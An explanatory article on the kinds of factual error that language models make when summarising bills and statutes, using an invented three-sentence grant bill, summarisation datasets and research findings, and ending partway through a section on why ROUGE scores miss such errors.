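# Factual errors in model-written summaries of bills, statutes and other legal texts, and how to detect them

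## What a summary of a bill or statute has to get right

A bill summary is a short, plain-language account of what a proposed law would do. In the US Congress, analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan office of the Library of Congress, write these summaries by hand. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills a year and state legislators tens of thousands more, but most state and local legislatures have no comparable summaries (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019, *BillSum*). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a summary of any of these bills in seconds. The drafts are fluent, but some contain statements that the bill does not support, such as naming the wrong agency or describing a clause that is not in the bill. People who read the summary instead of the bill will rarely notice these errors.

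Many people already rely on such drafts. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, has run a model over every bill in its database and generates a new summary whenever a new version of a bill appears. Its help page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assist*, warns that the company cannot guarantee complete accuracy and tells users to keep reading the text of bills that matter to them. Clients of Quorum, another tracking service, use its model to write bill descriptions for outside partners. Pluribus News (2025) reported that 44% of state legislative staff used AI tools in their work, up from 20% a year earlier. In KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026), some legislators said they had used a chatbot to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. During that session, the state House once voted on 113 bills in two days.

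The US House has conditionally approved versions of Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for staff, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an amendment to the annual defence bill whose summary entered the public record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is more cautious. Its director told a House committee that under 3% of the output in its trial of six models had met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

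### The parts of a bill

Take an invented bill of three sentences, the example bill:

> The Secretary of Labor, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, shall award grants to States. No State may receive more than $5,000,000. A State that has received funds under section 12 is not eligible.

An analyst might summarise it as "The bill requires the Secretary of Labor to award grants of up to $5 million to states." That sentence, the example reference, is a fair summary, even though it omits the consultation and the exclusion.

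Almost every word of the example bill affects its legal meaning. The Secretary of Labor awards the grants; the Secretary of Commerce must be consulted but has no power to award them. The $5,000,000 is the maximum for each state, so a summary that describes "a $5 million grant programme" wrongly presents one state's limit as the total. The word "shall" creates a duty. Under the convention in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide by the lawyers who draft bills for House members, "shall" requires an action, "may" permits it, and "may not" forbids it. Altaf Uddin, the Kansas legislature's chief information technology officer, told KMUW that adding or dropping a single "not" can reverse a bill's meaning.

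Definitions can mislead just as easily, because a defined term keeps its defined meaning even where ordinary usage differs. If a bill says that a term "means" A, B and C, the term covers only those things, but if it "includes" A, B and C, it may cover others too. The example bill does not define "States", and the drafting guide says drafters should settle whether a policy for the states also covers the territories and the District of Columbia. A summary that states either answer adds something that is not in the bill.

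What a bill leaves out can also have legal effect. The example bill gives no effective date, so by default it would take effect on enactment. It also names no total sum. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, language that requires or permits government action implicitly authorises an unlimited appropriation for that purpose, and drafters add an "authorization of appropriations" clause to limit the amount or the years. Authorising money is also different from providing it, which Congress normally does in a separate appropriations act. One bill that Kornilova and Eidelman reproduce, on grants for projects led by teachers, authorises $10 million for each of the fiscal years 2017 through 2021. A summary saying that the bill spends $50 million would add up the amounts correctly but mistake authorisation for spending.

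The same guide recommends putting the general rule first, then exceptions, special rules and transitional rules, with definitions, the effective date and funding towards the end. A summariser that relies on the opening of a text will therefore tend to include the general rule and omit its qualifications. In the example bill, the exclusion comes last, and readers have to follow a cross-reference to section 12 to learn which states it excludes.

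### Bills that edit other laws

Many bills consist wholly or largely of instructions for editing an existing law, rather than self-contained rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Bills Amend Statutes* (2008), a bill can insert words, strike words, or replace some words with others. The drafter can make these edits at separate points in the law or replace a whole provision. Separate edits make the changes easier to find but their combined effect harder to see. Replacing the whole provision lets readers see the new rule in full, but the bill does not show which parts of it are new.

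Kornilova and Eidelman give an example of a bill that can't be understood without the law it amends. It amends section 4(a)(1) of the Endangered Species Act by inserting a phrase that begins "with the consent of the Governor of each State", but the bill alone doesn't show what the governors would be consenting to. Paragraph (1) of the Act is where the government decides whether a species is endangered or threatened, so the insertion would apparently give governors a veto over listings. That is the one fact a summary needs, and finding it requires reading the bill alongside the Act.

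A summary can also confuse a bill's section numbers with those of the act it amends. Section 102 of a bill may rewrite section 203 of an existing act, for example. Drafters put the words to be added to the existing act in quotation marks. "This Act" and "section 5" refer to the existing act when they appear inside those marks and to the bill when they appear outside them. If the last sentence of the example bill were inside quotation marks, "section 12" would mean section 12 of the existing act. The definitions and general rules that already govern that part of the existing act also apply to the new words.

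*Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022), a CRS guide for congressional staff, advises that a reader sometimes has to mark up a copy of the existing statute to see what a bill would do. House and Senate rules require a committee to supply a comparison showing the changes when it reports a bill that amends existing law. People often want a summary earlier, when the bill has just been introduced and no committee has reported it.

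Human summarisers describe existing law as well as the bill. According to an archived Library of Congress page, Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts wrote an abstract of no more than about 250 words when a member introduced a bill, and a fuller digest, covering the effect on programmes and current law, once the bill advanced. In California, the Legislative Counsel writes a digest of each bill, which may start with existing law. One digest begins with the requirement that a bicycle ridden in the dark have a red rear reflector, then explains that the bill would also allow a red light with a built-in reflector. Without the first part, a reader could mistake the change for a new burden on cyclists, when it gives them another way to comply.

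A model given only the text of an amending bill can restate the edit ("inserts a phrase into section 4"), which is accurate but nearly useless. Or it can describe the existing law from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong.

### Faithful and factual

Researchers who study summarisation distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A statement in a summary is *faithful* if the *source* (here, the bill, statute or judgment being summarised) supports it, and *factual* if it is true in the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction in a study of one-sentence news summaries. The study counted paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, as supported. One of the articles was about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary gave the election year as 2016,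 which was correct but did not appear in the article.

A summary can have either property without the other. "The Labor Department, which dates from 1913, would award grants to states" is factual, but the date is not faithful to the example bill, which contains nothing about the department's history. If the bill opened with a congressional finding that the country has 48 states, a summary that repeated the finding would be faithful but not factual.

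Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. They accepted background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary. That seems right for sports reports, but there is good reason to be stricter with bills, because people will vote on the exact wording and courts will apply it. Killion notes that unless a provision contains an obvious technical error, a court may give effect to clear language even if Congress seems not to have intended it. If the sponsor of the example bill meant section 21 but wrote section 12, a summary that corrects the number without comment misdescribes the bill and hides a mistake that someone could still fix.

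Under a strict standard that compares a summary only with the bill, a correct account of existing law can count as unfaithful, even though this is what a reader of an amending bill most needs. A sensible solution is to treat the amended statute as part of the source, so that a reviewer can check each statement about current law against it.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

A machine can summarise a text in two basic ways. *Extractive* summarising copies important sentences from the source and joins them, while *abstractive* summarising writes new sentences. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) adds a hybrid, which extracts the important passages first and then rewrites them.

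The extractive systems that Kornilova and Eidelman built in 2019 show how the first kind works. A classifier gives each sentence $s$ of the bill a score $f(s)$, its estimate that the sentence belongs in a summary. It learns this from bills that already have human-written summaries, where sentences that share enough word pairs with the summary count as good ones. The program then picks sentences one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

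$$0.7\,f(s) - 0.3\,\mathrm{sim}(s, S),$$

where $S$ is the set of sentences chosen so far and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the candidate is to them. The second term keeps the program from choosing the same point twice. It stops at 2,000 characters.

An extractive summary cannot invent an agency, since every word comes from the source, but it can still mislead. A state that has received section 12 money would wrongly conclude that it can apply if it read only the first two sentences of the example bill, copied exactly. Nested lists add to the problem, because an item copied without the line that introduces it may make no sense or mean something different. Sometimes the bill also has no sentence that would serve as a summary. One bill on endangered species mostly lists the steps for handling a backlog of petitions. The CRS summary says simply that the bill establishes a process for this,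 but no sentence in the bill says so.

Abstractive summarising can produce that sentence. The older way to get a model to do it is to train it on pairs of sources and *reference summaries*, meaning human-written summaries of the same sources. For a source $x$ and a reference summary with words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training adjusts the model to raise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

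the log-probability it gives to each word of the reference in turn. Nothing in this sum compares the model's own sentences with the source. Maynez and colleagues made the point in 2020: the objective rewards a model for predicting the reference word by word, which does not necessarily reward it for being faithful.

In 2019 Kornilova and Eidelman set abstractive methods aside because the models they found, trained on news and Wikipedia, wrote ungrammatical text about bills. Models have long since overcome that problem, and the usual method today is to give a general-purpose model the bill and an instruction. *Thomson* (2026), which includes bill summarising among its tests of language models, opens its prompt with "The following is a US bill that we want to summarise", then gives the text and the instruction. Extractive methods are also still in use. *LexLattice* (2026) presents a new extractive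 system for EU law, and its survey of earlier work calls the extractive stage of a hybrid pipeline essential for keeping the generator's input faithful to the source. The generator can still introduce errors when it writes the summary from that input.

### BillSum and EUR-Lex-Sum

Most measurements of how well models summarise legislation rest on a few public collections of sources with reference summaries, and two matter most here.

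When Kornilova and Eidelman released BillSum in 2019, it held 22,218 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. The federal bills date from 1993 to 2018, and 3,269 of them form a test set. The California bills, from the 2015–2016 session, serve only to test whether methods carry over to another legislature. CRS analysts wrote the federal reference summaries, and California's Legislative Counsel wrote the state ones. The collection is still in use; *Thomson* tests models on both test sets in full.

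BillSum includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, on the grounds that short bills hardly need a summary and very long ones amount to several documents in one. After near-duplicates were also removed, about a fifth of the federal bills from the period remained. A good score on BillSum is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would summarize a thousand-page spending package.

The reference summaries are also necessarily selective. Barbara Perkins, who heads the CRS section responsible for them, said in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024) that analysts work out what a bill does and describe its major points in plain English. Sometimes the summaries omit a qualification. One BillSum bill caps federal aid to a women's business centre at $250,000 a year, but allows more if the centre has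 raised over $250,000 from non-federal sources. The reference summary, as Kornilova and Eidelman print it, gives the cap without the exception. A model-written summary that included the exception would be more faithful to the bill than the reference summary used to judge it.

*EUR-Lex-Sum* (Aumiller, Chouhan and Gertz, 2022) likewise pairs European Union legal acts with their official summaries, in all 24 official languages. It contains 31,987 pairs, ranging from 391 in Irish to 1,505 in French. The validation and test sets consist of the 375 acts that have a pair in every language. The summary writers follow EU drafting guidelines, which prescribe a template and recommend 500 to 700 words for the key points. They write in English, and the other 23 versions are translations, so an error in the English summary can be repeated in all of them.

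The collection is also harder to use for judging faithfulness because some summaries cover acts that are missing from the paired source. Between 20% and 30% of the summaries, depending on the language, cover several acts, and Aumiller and colleagues paired each of these with only the longest act. In English, about 47% of the words in those summaries do not occur in the paired act, compared with about 42% for summaries of a single act. New words are often paraphrase, but some of the gap must come from statements about the omitted acts. Those statements may be true even though the paired act does not support them.

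## The kinds of error and how each arises

A statement in a summary can be true even if the source doesn't support it, as in the EU summaries that cover several acts. A reviewer therefore needs to check separately where a statement came from and whether it is correct.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An *intrinsic error* misrepresents something in the source. An *extrinsic error* adds something that the source does not contain. Maynez and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020, using the article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary contained the phrase "Former London mayor", an intrinsic error that combined words from the article into a wrong description. The added year, 2016, was extrinsic. Anyone with the source can refute an intrinsic error. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language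 Generation* (2022) points out, so the reader has to check it elsewhere.

Anyone comparing studies should first check how each one defines "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) calls a statement "extrinsic" if it has no basis in the model's training data, and "intrinsic" if it contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text. Under those definitions, an invented clause in a bill summary is an intrinsic error.

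Extrinsic additions about the law can be true, outdated or false. Suppose that an existing programme pays each state up to $3 million, and that the limit was $2 million until last year. A model summarising the example bill might add that states can currently receive $3 million, which is true, $2 million, which is outdated, or $4 million, which is false. The bill supports none of these figures, and a reader could not tell from the wording which is true.

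Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, measured how often the details that a model adds to a summary are true. They checked every person, place, date and number (2,838 in all) in 800 summaries of news articles by BART, a summarisation model of that period. About 68% followed from the article. Another 15.5% did not but were true, such as the first name and title of a "Mr Juncker" whom the article identified only by surname. A further 14.8% were not in the article and, as far as the annotators could establish, not true, which means that only about half of BART's additions were correct.

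Cao and colleagues had no class for expired facts, but a classification of legal errors needs one because later documents keep replacing earlier ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes how an answer about contracts, regulations or technical standards can quote a provision correctly and still be wrong, because the provision had already been replaced before the date in question. Early summarisers also had this weakness. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of that time on texts from 2010 to 2022 and found that stored knowledge significantly affected how faithfully they summarised texts newer than their training data.

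Readers do not always welcome an addition, even a true one. *FaithBench* (2024) calls an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. Whether an addition to a bill summary is benign depends heavily on who is reading.

Intrinsic errors have probably become more common relative to extrinsic ones as methods changed. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in news summaries by the better-scoring models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Of these, 83 misrepresented the article and 17 added to it, and one small model, OLMo 7B, wrote 11 of the 17. In BART's summaries, Cao and colleagues had found about 15 additions for every misrepresentation. The comparison is rough because they counted only names, dates and numbers, which would miss a changed verb, and because the two studies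 used different news collections. If it holds, someone reviewing a summary today should expect misstated provisions more often than invented ones.

### Errors that change what a bill would do

General typologies sort errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. *Where did you get that?* (2025), adapting an earlier scheme, separates a wrong predicate (the action or relation), a wrong entity, a wrong circumstance such as a time or place, and content from outside the article. Legal typologies use lawyers' categories instead. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, list five types: a wrong law name, a wrong section number, an invented provision, a real provision cited for the wrong issue, and advice that contradicts the law. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, developed 27 classes with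 legal practitioners, including a wrong paragraph, an ignored proviso, a wrong deadline and one party confused with another. Both schemes were made for answers to legal questions, and neither has a class for treating a bill as already law.

The example bill is short enough to show the errors that matter most. Here is Summary A:

> The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to award grants of up to $50 million to states.

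The summary contains two intrinsic errors. The bill mentions the Secretary of Commerce only as someone to consult. The likely cause is that two similar titles appear close together near a single verb, and the model attaches the verb to the wrong one. Ravichander and colleagues found that wrong entities and wrong predicates were common among the intrinsic errors they coded, but their count doesn't show why models make these errors, so this explanation is a conjecture.

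The model probably adds the extra zero when it rewrites "$5,000,000" as "$50 million". Copying the figure would avoid the conversion. Errors in dates are more often additions. The example bill contains no dates, so "beginning in fiscal year 2027" would be an extrinsic error, and an easy one to make because spending bills often name fiscal years. In a further sample of OLMo 7B's errors, about 30% of the additions concerned time.

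A wrong section number is harder to notice, because a summary that excludes states that received funds under "section 21" reads just as well as one with the correct "section 12". *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this sort in summaries of EU law by several systems. One summary gave Regulation 2017/1938, on the security of gas supply, as 2017/1939. Another turned a regulation into a decision with the same number. The rest of a sentence usually doesn't help a writer recover a lost digit, and people make the same mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) lists several examples from real court briefs, including a case cited to volume 587 of a law report instead of volume 567.

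Summary D changes one word of the example reference:

> The bill allows the Secretary of Labor to award grants of up to $5 million to states.

The change turns a duty into a choice. A Secretary who awarded nothing would comply with the bill as Summary D describes it but violate the actual text. Many grant bills only permit an agency to act, so the model probably defaults to the wording most common in its training data.

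Models omit conditions and exceptions partly because these tend to come late in a bill, and partly because a short summary has little room for them. "Every state may receive up to $5 million" is false of the example bill, because a state that has received section 12 funds is not eligible. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers the related error of presenting speculative, uncertain or conditional information as definite.

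A summary can also show false certainty by presenting a proposal as law in force, as in "States receive up to $5 million each from the Labor Department." This mistake is easy to make because drafters write a bill as it will read once enacted, so nothing in the three sentences shows that Congress has yet to pass them. A model given only those sentences has to get the bill's status from the instruction or from its knowledge of how bills work.

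Finally, Summary C adds a clause to the example reference:

> The bill requires the Secretary of Labor to award grants of up to $5 million to states and creates a national apprenticeship registry.

The registry is an extrinsic error and is false, but it is plausible because the Labor Department does deal with apprenticeships. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on the work of Korean courts, describes the same pattern. In one case about a party's mental capacity to sign a mortgage, the invented elements all resembled concepts that arise in capacity disputes, but they reversed the outcome.

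### Whether an omission is an error

The previous section called the example reference a fair summary, even though it leaves out the consultation and the exclusion. Researchers disagree about when an omission makes a summary unfair.

On one view, omission is separate from faithfulness, because a summary has to leave things out and each sentence that remains can be accurate. *TriBench-Ko* treats omission and hallucination as different failures. This distinction does not make omission less serious. As the paper's error analysis notes, when a summary reaches the right conclusion but leaves out a legally essential part, a reader without the source has little sign that anything is missing.

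Zhou and colleagues take the other view, and their typology counts an ignored exception or a dropped material fact as a hallucination. Their reason is easy to see in law, because leaving out an exception changes the rule. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) takes a middle position. Its "decontextualization" category covers summary sentences that lose an important qualification or present a hypothetical as fact, if the loss is large enough to change the interpretation. The category is part of a scheme for sentences that are hard to call either faithful or unfaithful.

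A reviewer can test an omission by reading the remaining sentence as if it were complete and asking whether it is still true of the bill. Ravichander and colleagues applied a similar test to simplified texts, counting a deletion as an error only if it created an unsupported fact. Of 100 faulty statements, 7% involved such a deletion. By this test, "every state may receive up to $5 million" is unfaithful, while "grants of up to $5 million to states" barely passes. But either wording would mislead an official in a state that has already received section 12 money. A reviewer therefore also needs a list of what the summary must include, because checking only the sentences in the summary won't reveal what was left out.

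### Reference summaries that contain more than the source

Older summarisation models learned to add facts partly because the summaries they were trained on contained facts that weren't in the source text. Suppose an analyst knew that a related programme began in 2014 and put this in the summary of a bill that contains no date. A model trained on this summary has to predict the year, but nothing in the bill favours 2014 over 2013. It can improve its score only by memorising the fact or learning that summaries tend to have a year at about this point. Given a new bill, it then writes a plausible year. Maynez and colleagues described such a model as working more like an open-ended language model than a summariser.

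Experimental evidence supports this, though it is old and concerns news. Cao and colleagues used a classifier to find entities in the reference summaries that were probably false, then trained a model with a penalty for reproducing them. The new summaries were significantly more factual and copied no more from the source articles. This suggests that the bad references had caused at least some of the model's errors.

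Such additions are common in some fields. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) found that human-written summaries of computer code and of groups of news articles were notably less consistent with their sources than GPT-4's, and suggested extrinsic additions as the reason. The explanation applies directly to models trained on BillSum or EUR-Lex-Sum, but it is a conjecture for a general-purpose model given only the bill and an instruction.

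### The usual phrase and the phrase in the bill

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the source, the instruction and what it has written so far, and then selects one. Patterns learned in training also affect these probabilities. After "The bill", the word "shall" in the example bill makes "requires" more likely, but other grant bills in the training data give "authorizes" some probability too. If that probability were 20%, a system that selects tokens in proportion to their probabilities would write the wrong verb in about one draft out of five. The sentence would still read fluently, because the model would choose the remaining words to fit that verb.

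Cao and colleagues found a way to measure the pull of habit. For an entity $e$ in a summary, with the rest of the summary as context $c$ and the source $x$, they compared

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P(e \mid c, x).$$

One way to check an entity is to compare its probability under two models, one that can see the source and one that can't. The reasoning is that seeing the source should do little to raise the probability of a wrong entity. A classifier that used both probabilities, along with whether the entity appeared in the source, correctly judged whether an entity was true 91% of the time, compared with 81% using appearance in the source alone.

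On the simpler task of spotting additions, checking whether the entity appears in the source did almost as well as the full method, at 92.9% against 93.1%. But Cao and colleagues had removed intrinsic errors from the data, and this check can miss those. It would pass the "Commerce" in Summary A, for example, because the word occurs in the bill.

These experiments link an entity's probability to its truth in BART's news summaries. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) used a more direct test, MemoTrap, which checks whether a model falls back on memorised text. Neither study tested the verbs used in legislation, so the idea that a familiar phrase turns "shall" into "allows" is only a reasonable guess based on how the models work.

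### Knowledge from pretraining

A model also learns a good deal of law during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. That knowledge may conflict with the bill it is summarizing, particularly when the bill is meant to change existing law.

Recent experiments suggest that current models usually follow the document even when it is wrong. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 short factual questions, each preceded by a sentence with a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a 2021 experiment that replaced the right names in passages with wrong ones, models ignored the document about 47% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes much of that difference to the 2021 passages, which were no longer coherent after the names were replaced.

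How often a model follows the document depends heavily on the conditions, however. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the contradicting sentence, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed the document less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so even when it had not answered first, following the document in about 95% of cases for obscure facts and 72% for famous ones. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

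This suggests that a plain request to summarise an attached bill is fairly safe from interference. The risk is higher if the user first asks the model what the law on a subject is and then pastes in a bill that changes it. It is also higher if the user asks how the bill differs from current law without supplying that law, because the model must then draw on its own knowledge. These are extrapolations from an experiment that used questions about films and books with one-sentence documents, whereas a bill may run to hundreds of pages.

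The evidence is clearer, and the results are worse, when a model has to rely on its own knowledge of the law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese civil judgments issued after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. With reasoning switched on, all nine scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases that the older statutes still governed. In between 69% and 94% of their errors, the models applied the new code to an old-law case.

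When Huang and colleagues showed the same models a provision and asked which version it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. All of them also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies, so lack of knowledge does not explain this error. More reasoning rarely helped, but a hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 10% to 13% with the hint.

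So a model may present outdated law as current, which is the more familiar error, or it may summarise an older bill or judgment as if today's law had applied at the time. This evidence comes from questions about which law applies, not from summaries, but it does show that a model can have learned both versions of a law and still use the wrong one.

### Long documents

Some errors arise because part of the text never reaches the model. Early systems cut off input that was too long. Bendahman and colleagues could not use Legal-Pegasus, a summariser built for legal text, because it accepts only 1,024 tokens and the EU acts they worked with average about 12,000. Less than a tenth of a typical act would have fit, so the summary would have missed most of its provisions.

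Current models accept far longer inputs, but the software around them may still split a document into parts, summarise each part and then merge the results. Suppose such a system split the example bill after its second sentence. The second part would read, in full, "A State that has received funds under section 12 is not eligible." Because this part doesn't state what the State is not eligible for, the model could either leave that out, which would make the sentence useless, or guess. It might also drop the exclusion when merging, since nothing in that part shows what the exclusion limits. Separating a definition from the term it defines would cause the same problem. Splitting removes context, but how often this produces a wrong sentence about a bill depends on where the cuts fall.

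A model that receives the whole text can still use it unevenly. As it writes each word, it weights the parts of the input by their apparent relevance (a mechanism called attention), and a brief exception on page 300 may get little weight. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections, including EUR-Lex-Sum. The models kept closer to the order of the source than the human writers did, and condensed it less. A writer who works through a bill in order, with a word limit, may well run short of space before reaching the exceptions at the end. It is a conjecture that this happens in these models, because the study measured the order and length of the summaries and did not trace particular omissions.

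### Amendments without the amended law

Suppose the example bill were an amendment that read: "Section 8 is amended by striking '$3,000,000' and inserting '$5,000,000'." A model given only this text can report that a figure rises from $3 million to $5 million, but it needs section 8 to explain that the figure is the most a state can receive in grants. Without that section, the model may fill the gap from memory, with the same version problems that Huang and colleagues found.

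*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) counted words such as "amended", "replaced" and "repealed" in 40 Greek laws from 2019 to 2025. These words clustered in the opening articles, typically the first five, which tend to hold a law's scope and main provisions. In laws with this structure, the articles most important to explain in a summary also depend most on other texts.

Supplying the existing law solves the problem only if it is the right version. *NitiBench+* (late 2026) tested this by giving models questions on Thai law with either the text in force at the relevant time or the current text. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the rule at issue, using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points. On 331 questions where the amendment had changed only the wording, it made no difference. Where the provision had since been repealed, agreement with the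 court fell from 58.4% to 53.9%. The models evidently used the text they received, even when it was the wrong version. This is good experimental evidence that the version of a statute matters, but the test involved answering questions, so applying the result to summaries of amending bills is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Finding the right version of a law also takes work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* notes that records of amendments are seldom complete and that consolidated texts, which merge a law with its later changes, lag behind new amendments.

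### Additions made on purpose

An amending bill makes little sense without the surrounding law, so a good summary often has to include information from outside the bill. Bendahman and colleagues argue that legal experts deliberately add outside knowledge to give context and history, and that a summariser should learn to do the same.

They studied the English part of EUR-Lex-Sum and a private collection called Légibase, which has about 8,500 French documents on local government law, with summaries by experts who follow changes in the law. In both, they extracted the names of laws, organisations, places and people from the expert summaries and looked for them in the sources. They report that 66% of these names in the EU summaries and 68% in the French ones were absent from the source, though their printed counts for the EU summaries give about 62%. Most were references to other laws.

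The figure for EU law probably overstates how much the experts added from their own knowledge, because some EUR-Lex-Sum summaries also cover acts that are missing from the paired source. This seems to be true of Bendahman and colleagues' first example, where the summary lists four regulations on prospectuses and the paired source is only one of them. The summary's writer may have worked from all four regulations without adding anything.

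They tried to predict which outside entities an expert would mention. They built a graph that links each document to the entities in it, to its subject and to similar documents. For a new document, the program collects entities up to three links away and places 20 of them in front of the text. They then trained LED, a summarisation model for long documents, on input of this form. The most successful versions were trained on lists that contained irrelevant entities as well as useful ones, as the lists for new documents would.

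The suggestions were often wrong. On the EU acts, the program found 36% of the outside laws that the experts had mentioned, and only 21% of the laws it suggested were among them. Even so, the summaries changed in the intended direction:

| Measure, EU acts | Document only | Mixed list in training | Correct list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' outside entities that the summary includes | 19% | 30% | 38% |
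| Summary's entities that are experts' outside entities | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Summary's entities absent from the expert summary | 73% | 68% | 60% |

The last column shows an upper limit, obtained by giving the model the experts' actual additions where these occurred elsewhere in the collection. Bendahman and colleagues call the last row "non-factual", which is misleading because it counts any entity missing from the expert summary, including correct ones taken straight from the source. The 68% is therefore not a rate of false statements. On the French documents, the same measure fell from 94% to 81%, but the share of useful additions that the summaries included rose only from 9% to 10%.

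These results support the method only modestly. For each useful outside reference, the EU summaries still contained about eight entities that the expert had not mentioned, and they still gave wrong regulation numbers. Bendahman and colleagues did not have people evaluate the summaries. Their only general-purpose language model was Mixtral 8x7B, from before 2025, used with a basic prompt and no extra training, so the results also don't show how current models would perform. Their observation about expert practice will stay useful longer than these results.

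The strict view, by contrast, is that a summary should contain nothing from outside its source. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this view to faithful summarisation in general, treating any content without a basis in the input as undesired. Ravichander and colleagues applied the same rule and counted an unsupported statement as an error even when it was true. For a bill, the rule has a practical advantage, because a reviewer needs only one document to settle every question.

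Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who more often add context intentionally, while models more often fabricate it. Their results support this for articles that explain science to the public, where human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source but recovered when checked against outside knowledge. For EU law, the human summaries did not fall below the models' average even on the source-only check. But Bendahman and colleagues had found, using an older automatic score, that expert summaries of EU acts matched their sources less well than most machine-written ones. The two studies used different scores and different models, so it is hard to say how much expert additions lower the scores of EU law summaries.

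The disagreement arises partly because summaries have different readers. Légibase serves people who monitor the law for a living. They want to know which earlier decree a new one builds on, and they can recognise a reference that looks wrong. A legislator about to vote, or a citizen deciding whether a grant is available, needs to know what the text itself would do, and may be unable to tell which statements in a summary the model added.

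The origin of the addition matters even more. An expert who mentions a related regulation has normally looked it up, and a colleague can do the same. When a model adds the reference from memory, it hasn't consulted a document, and the reference looks the same whether its number is right or wrong. An account of existing law therefore belongs in a bill summary, as it does in California's digests, when it is based on a text the reviewer also has and is clearly separated from the description of the bill.

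## Why ROUGE and similar scores miss these errors

Checking thousands of summaries against their sources by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a program score them. For about twenty years the standard choice has been ROUGE, an *overlap metric*, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced it as an automatic substitute for human graders. At the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest of the time, even a simple manual evaluation would have taken over 3,000 hours, while ROUGE takes seconds. But ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the source, and many of the errors that matter in a bill summary change only a word or two, so they may barely affect the score.

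### ROUGE on the example bill

ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Suppose that the model's summary contains $s$ of these units, the reference summary contains $r$, and they have $m$ in common. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both texts. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{s+r}.$$

*Precision* ($P$) is the share of the summary that also appears in the reference. *Recall* ($R$) is the share of the reference that also appears in the summary. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone, but most papers now report F1.

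ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, with $s$ and $r$ as word counts and $m$ as the length of the longest common subsequence. That subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

The example reference, "The bill requires the Secretary of Labor to award grants of up to $5 million to states", has 17 words if "$5" counts as one. Summary D replaces "requires" with "allows" and keeps the other 16 words, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 16/17, or 0.94. Summary B, the correct paraphrase, is "States could each receive as much as $5 million in grants from the Labor Department". It has 15 words and shares only six with the reference ("states", "$5", "million", "grants", "the" and "Labor"), so its F1 is 12/32, or 0.38.

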